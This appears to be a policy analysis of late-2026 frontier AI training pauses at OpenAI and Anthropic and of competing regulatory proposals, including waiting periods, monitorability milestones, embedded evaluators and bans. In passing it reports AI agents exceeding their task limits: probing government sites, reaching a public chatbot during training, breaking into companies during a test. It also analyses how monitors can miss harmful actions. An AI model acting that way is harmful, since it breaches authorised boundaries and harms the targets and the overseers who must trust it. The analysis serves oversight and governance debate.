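| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Reinforcement learning for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Work with Astra that met new security requirements | OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards | No figure | Only what OpenAI publishes |
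| OpenAI pauses work on its strongest models (September) | Their training, evaluation and use with tools | Safety and security work | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | Only what OpenAI publishes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A public release planned for October | Work on later models | None made public | No figure | Whether the model is on sale |
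| Anthropic delays pretraining (November to January) | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research projects and new releases | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | Six weeks | The start date, if evaluators have access |
| Anthropic tries a 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research on stronger ones | Safety and security research | 14 days after training ends | No figure | Usage logs, if evaluators have access |

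Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in critical software. In June the company released a different version without access to those abilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*. But when Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic again offered it only to vetted organisations. Restricted access now looks more like Anthropic's normal way of selling its most dangerous models than a delay. The restrictions may also fail to keep others out. Freedom Bunker, a blog hostile to the company, claims that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day.

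OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face incident and described the pause in *Path to Astra*. In September it stopped work on its most capable models after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

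By the end of November, OpenAI was writing about that pause in the past tense. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* mentions that by then OpenAI had also classified a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in self-improvement, which it could hardly have done without evaluating the model. The pause has evidently ended, at least in part, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the evidence that made it confident enough to resume.

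OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving the model delayed the series only briefly, as GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about two months.

Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage, pretraining. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has used the time to build highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, it now also assesses whether the advance would make a model harder to monitor. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier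 models until it is better at detecting misuse. The company has postponed the internal deployment of one frontier model as well, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Amodei presents all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### What rivals released meanwhile

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October and had added Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon by 18 November, making four models in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* explains that Google offers Argon, the most powerful of them, only to a limited number of organisations. Anthropic similarly restricts Mythos.

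Releasing four models in seven weeks is less dramatic than it sounds. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon ranks third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on the firm's index of coding agents. But Neon is a mid-tier model that Google advertises mainly for its speed and price, and Artificial Analysis describes its gain over Carbon as small.

Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." In China, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

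None of this shows how much the six-week delay hurt Anthropic. The models it released in November had finished pretraining long before, and the delay will matter only when the next Claude would otherwise have been ready. That is unlikely to be before spring 2027, because pretraining a large model takes about three months and post-training follows.

### Evidence of cost

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The rise does not by itself show that investors thought the delay cost nothing, or even that they approved of it.

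But Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its price had been volatile. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell below the $83 offer price and had recovered to about $92 before that Monday. Index funds also have to buy a company's shares when it joins their index, whatever it has said about safety, and other investors may buy in advance. Anthropic is due to join the Russell 1000 on 14 December and the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100*. The effect of index buying is hard to predict, since SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 per cent on the day the company entered the Nasdaq 100.

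Amodei also wrote in his essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly for security, and that Claude had sped up this work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as investors noticed the passage, according to Mynavi News. People who bought Anthropic may have been thinking about its potential to replace other companies' software rather than about a training run in January.

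The companies' own statements are not much better as evidence. OpenAI gives no figure for the revenue, customers or months it lost to its September pause. Both companies benefit from describing their caution as a sacrifice, because that makes a better argument for common rules than a delay that did them little harm.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff is more convincing. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and plans to move more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of its workforce, but they come from the teams that would otherwise be building the next model. Anthropic would have had little reason to move them if it had merely missed its schedule, as one critic on social media alleged.

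The critic could still be partly right. In its October prospectus, Anthropic said the postponement was meant to protect model weights from theft, and a month later Amodei gave better alignment as a second purpose. The delay may have started for one reason and later proved useful for another. Anthropic's planning records from the summer would help show whether the training run was otherwise ready to start in November.

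### Amodei's five principles

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. One company that goes back on its promises could endanger the public, he argues, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His essay of 30 November therefore outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
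2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A much more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
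5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He writes, "Any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

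The wait is the most concrete part of the plan. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control. The wait's effect depends on how long training takes. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could produce in a year if it had to train each one and then wait before using it to help build the next.

| Time to train a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
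|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference at today's training times. A 60-day wait would make a much bigger difference and would become more valuable as training got faster. If a developer cut its training time to a month, the 60-day wait would still limit it to about four generations a year, the same number it could manage today with no wait.

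These figures assume that nothing else takes time and that older models contribute nothing while the new one waits. In practice, researchers would keep using the previous model to prepare the next training run, so the wait would slow them less than the table indicates. The wait also limits only how often a new generation arrives, not how much each one improves. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

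"Much more capable" also needs a definition. If it meant a gain of five points on a capability index, a developer could train a series of models, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small improvements added up.

Anthropic had been more specific about which companies a law should cover. In June it proposed rules for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also wanted the government to review the criteria every year and eventually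 replace the computing threshold with one based on capability. The November essay relies on capability thresholds but proposes no values for them.

### Altman and Brockman's two principles

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a much shorter statement. Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

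The first principle would apply even if alignment succeeded. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even an aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Amodei's plan has no equivalent principle, because a sufficiently safe and secure model could in principle pass every threshold he has in mind. OpenAI's proposal is stricter on this point, though it would let the limits rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

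Perplexity is an odd unit for that limit because it ranks models against one another but doesn't show how they compare with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small language models already predicted the next token better than people did. OpenAI would need other tests to decide how far ahead of people a model was, and it does not name them.

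| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A qualified agency would set it; no values yet | Perplexity alongside other evaluations; no values yet |
| Safety milestone | Improvements in safety and security that match the capability | Ability to monitor models, for the first threshold; later ones open |
| Enforcer | Government agencies, with licensed testers | Open |
| Penalty | A block on training, internal use or release; liability for negligence | Open |

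Amodei suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, could set the thresholds. Altman and Brockman want shared standards that developers apply consistently, but they don't specify a role for government.

An agency with the power to block a training run can use it only if it learns of the run in time. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model would already have the benefit, and accounts of Amodei's essay mention no fine for this. The effect of any penalty would depend heavily on how well inspectors could detect secret training. Suppose a forbidden model is worth $10 billion to its developer, even if inspectors discover it. If they have a 25% chance of discovering it, a fine would have to exceed $40 billion to make the run unprofitable. If they have a 90% chance, a fine of a little over $11 billion would be enough.

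Altman and Brockman end by saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every developer should be willing to commit to the same. Hardly any developer would refuse, but as with OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival, other companies have no way to tell when the commitment would apply.

### Why the safety milestone needs a definition

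Both plans have the form that the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay until protections Y are in place. Most of the argument about definitions has concerned X, which determines when the delay begins, but Y determines when it ends. If X were defined exactly and Y vaguely, a developer would stop at the right time but could start again whenever it liked.

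OpenAI's milestone for the first threshold is "monitorability", roughly how well people, usually helped by other models, can notice a model doing something it shouldn't. The choice makes sense because OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. But "monitorability" could still mean very different things in practice.

Suppose the standard required a monitor to catch 95 per cent of harmful actions. A developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and 100 of them include a harmful action. The monitor flags 95 of these, but it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless tasks, producing about 10,000 false alarms. If staff have time to check only 500 alarms, chosen at random, they will find about five of the 100 harmful tasks, even though the developer has met the standard.

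A usable definition would therefore also have to limit false alarms and specify how quickly someone must respond to a real alarm. It would have to specify who devises the harmful actions for the test, since a developer's own staff may think of the ones their monitor already catches. It would also have to set the number of planted attempts, because small samples prove little, as in capability tests.

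The definition should also specify which model the monitor has to watch. A developer can test its monitor only on models that exist, but the limit applies to a model it hasn't trained yet. A monitor that works well on Astra might fail on a stronger model that writes down less of its reasoning. One test at the beginning wouldn't be enough, so passing the milestone could allow training to start, with further tests at fixed points along the way.

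Amodei's phrase, "corresponding improvements in safety and security", is even vaguer. Anthropic reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is probably progress, but the total doesn't include undiscovered issues, and a thief needs only one of those.

Security teams could estimate how many faults remain by adapting a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a second, independent team searched the systems as they were before the repairs and found 1,000 faults, of which 900 were among the original 18,000. The first team would then seem to have found about 90 per cent of the faults, which implies 20,000 in all and 2,000 still open. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to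 miss the same difficult ones. Even so, somebody could check a milestone such as "fewer than 500 estimated faults remaining", unlike "improved security".

### Embedded evaluators and their first results

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision. Government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks. They can demand documents, and the bank can't remove them for finding something embarrassing. Evaluators at Anthropic, by contrast, are there at the company's invitation.

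Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic has since begun working with them. It also works with METR, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's November study of the company's pace is an early example of what outsiders can learn from inside. METR estimated that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up, which nobody could have worked out from public test scores.

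However, readers have to take the estimate largely on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company withheld much of it for commercial reasons. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for secrecy, since the evidence may reveal how it trains its models. A second evaluator with the same access could check whether the redacted evidence supports the first evaluator's conclusion and publish the answer without revealing the evidence.

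Evaluators can check some promises much more easily than others. A person with access to Anthropic's computing schedule would almost certainly notice a frontier pretraining run that started in December. The 14-day wait is harder to verify, because a researcher might ask the new model for advice about its successor in a conversation that looks like safety work, and only detailed logs would show it.

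Without outside observers inside AI companies, the public depends on the companies to report their own mistakes. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, according to KTVU, and Google disclosed it in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Outsiders who notice an attack may be unable to prove whose model was responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the evaluation group Transluce found tactics that matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

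### Agreements between companies and governments

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it and noted that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation for the whole industry. The accord could make inspection normal, which would help a later law, but it sets no capability level at which anyone has to stop.

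Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, which would test frontier models from within the US government, could set that level, doing much the same job that Amodei gives to CAISSI. Nate Soares complained that Hassabis hadn't said what should happen to a dangerous model. Amodei's plan addresses this by letting regulators block the model. The two proposals are fairly compatible, and a government would need both the technical staff to run the tests and the legal power to act on the results.

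Competition law is more of an obstacle to OpenAI's approach than to Amodei's. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading developers not to improve their products beyond a certain point might look like one. Making the promise for safety reasons may not protect it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

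Courts are generally more tolerant of technical standards than of price agreements, so a shared safety test would be easier to defend than a shared ceiling. Companies may also lobby together for a law, and a limit imposed by Congress needs no agreement among them. Altman and Brockman's shared standards could require an antitrust exemption or active government supervision, though their statement mentions neither. Freedom Bunker reports that Zuckerberg has told developers to police themselves without forming a cartel.

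Agreement between countries is further away. Scientific American points out that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliges them to. After Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. Amodei applauds these steps. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't let either government see how fast the other is training models.

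### Incumbents and the regulator

Critics disagree about whom Amodei's limits would protect. Le Pogam thinks they would favour the leading companies over newcomers. The critic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule thinks they would force the leaders to wait while Anthropic caught up. Both effects are possible, because compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, while a ceiling on capability restricts the first company to reach it and lets those behind continue advancing.

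A law can spare most small companies by covering only large ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems instead of particular models or uses. American regulators already do this in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Anthropic's June criteria would exempt nearly every start-up, but they would cover a newcomer that spent $1 billion a year on research before it had much to sell. Such a company is probably the most likely to challenge the incumbents, but being new is a poor reason to exempt a company that can train a dangerous model.

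Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. They might block a harmless model for fear of blame, or approve a dangerous one because they depended on the company for expertise. Amodei's comparison with aviation supports this objection as well as his own case. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the authorities grounded it.

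Amodei proposes some protection against a weak regulator. States could impose stricter rules, and a company that met every federal requirement would still be liable for harm it caused through negligence. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both proposals. Neither would help a developer if an overcautious official blocked its harmless model. To protect that developer, the law would need clear procedures, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. Exact thresholds would also help, because a court can check whether a model's score exceeded a threshold far more easily than it can judge whether an official's concern was justified.

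### Whether slowing is enough

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any regulator could judge which models are safe. They argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose in future. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also helped to write the analysis that cautiously supported a limit on pretraining loss. The two positions are consistent, because a crude limit that applies to all models doesn't depend on tests that can separate safe models from dangerous ones.

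Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive federal regulations. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and says the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

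The comparison is fair if the cliff is close and its edge is sharp. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely with enough care, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. A 90-day wait is far too short if he is wrong about safety, but if he is right, a permanent ban would give up great benefits in medicine and science. An American law alone also wouldn't bind China.

A ban on superintelligent AI also needs a clear definition. Computers have surpassed people at chess for decades, and recent models have solved mathematical problems that people couldn't. If "superintelligent" means better than every person at every intellectual task, a company could automate all of its AI research before the ban applied. A looser definition might outlaw models that are already on sale. It would be easier to tell when the temporary pause should end, because anyone can see whether Congress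 has passed a set of regulations, but their passage wouldn't show that the models had become safer.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of Amodei's proposals but doesn't believe Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was the weak draft that leaked in October, which would also have overridden some state laws. He suggests turning Amodei's essay into a strong federal bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Democrats take control of Congress in January, so somebody may well introduce such a bill. Trump, who has vowed never to "stifle" AI, could still veto it.
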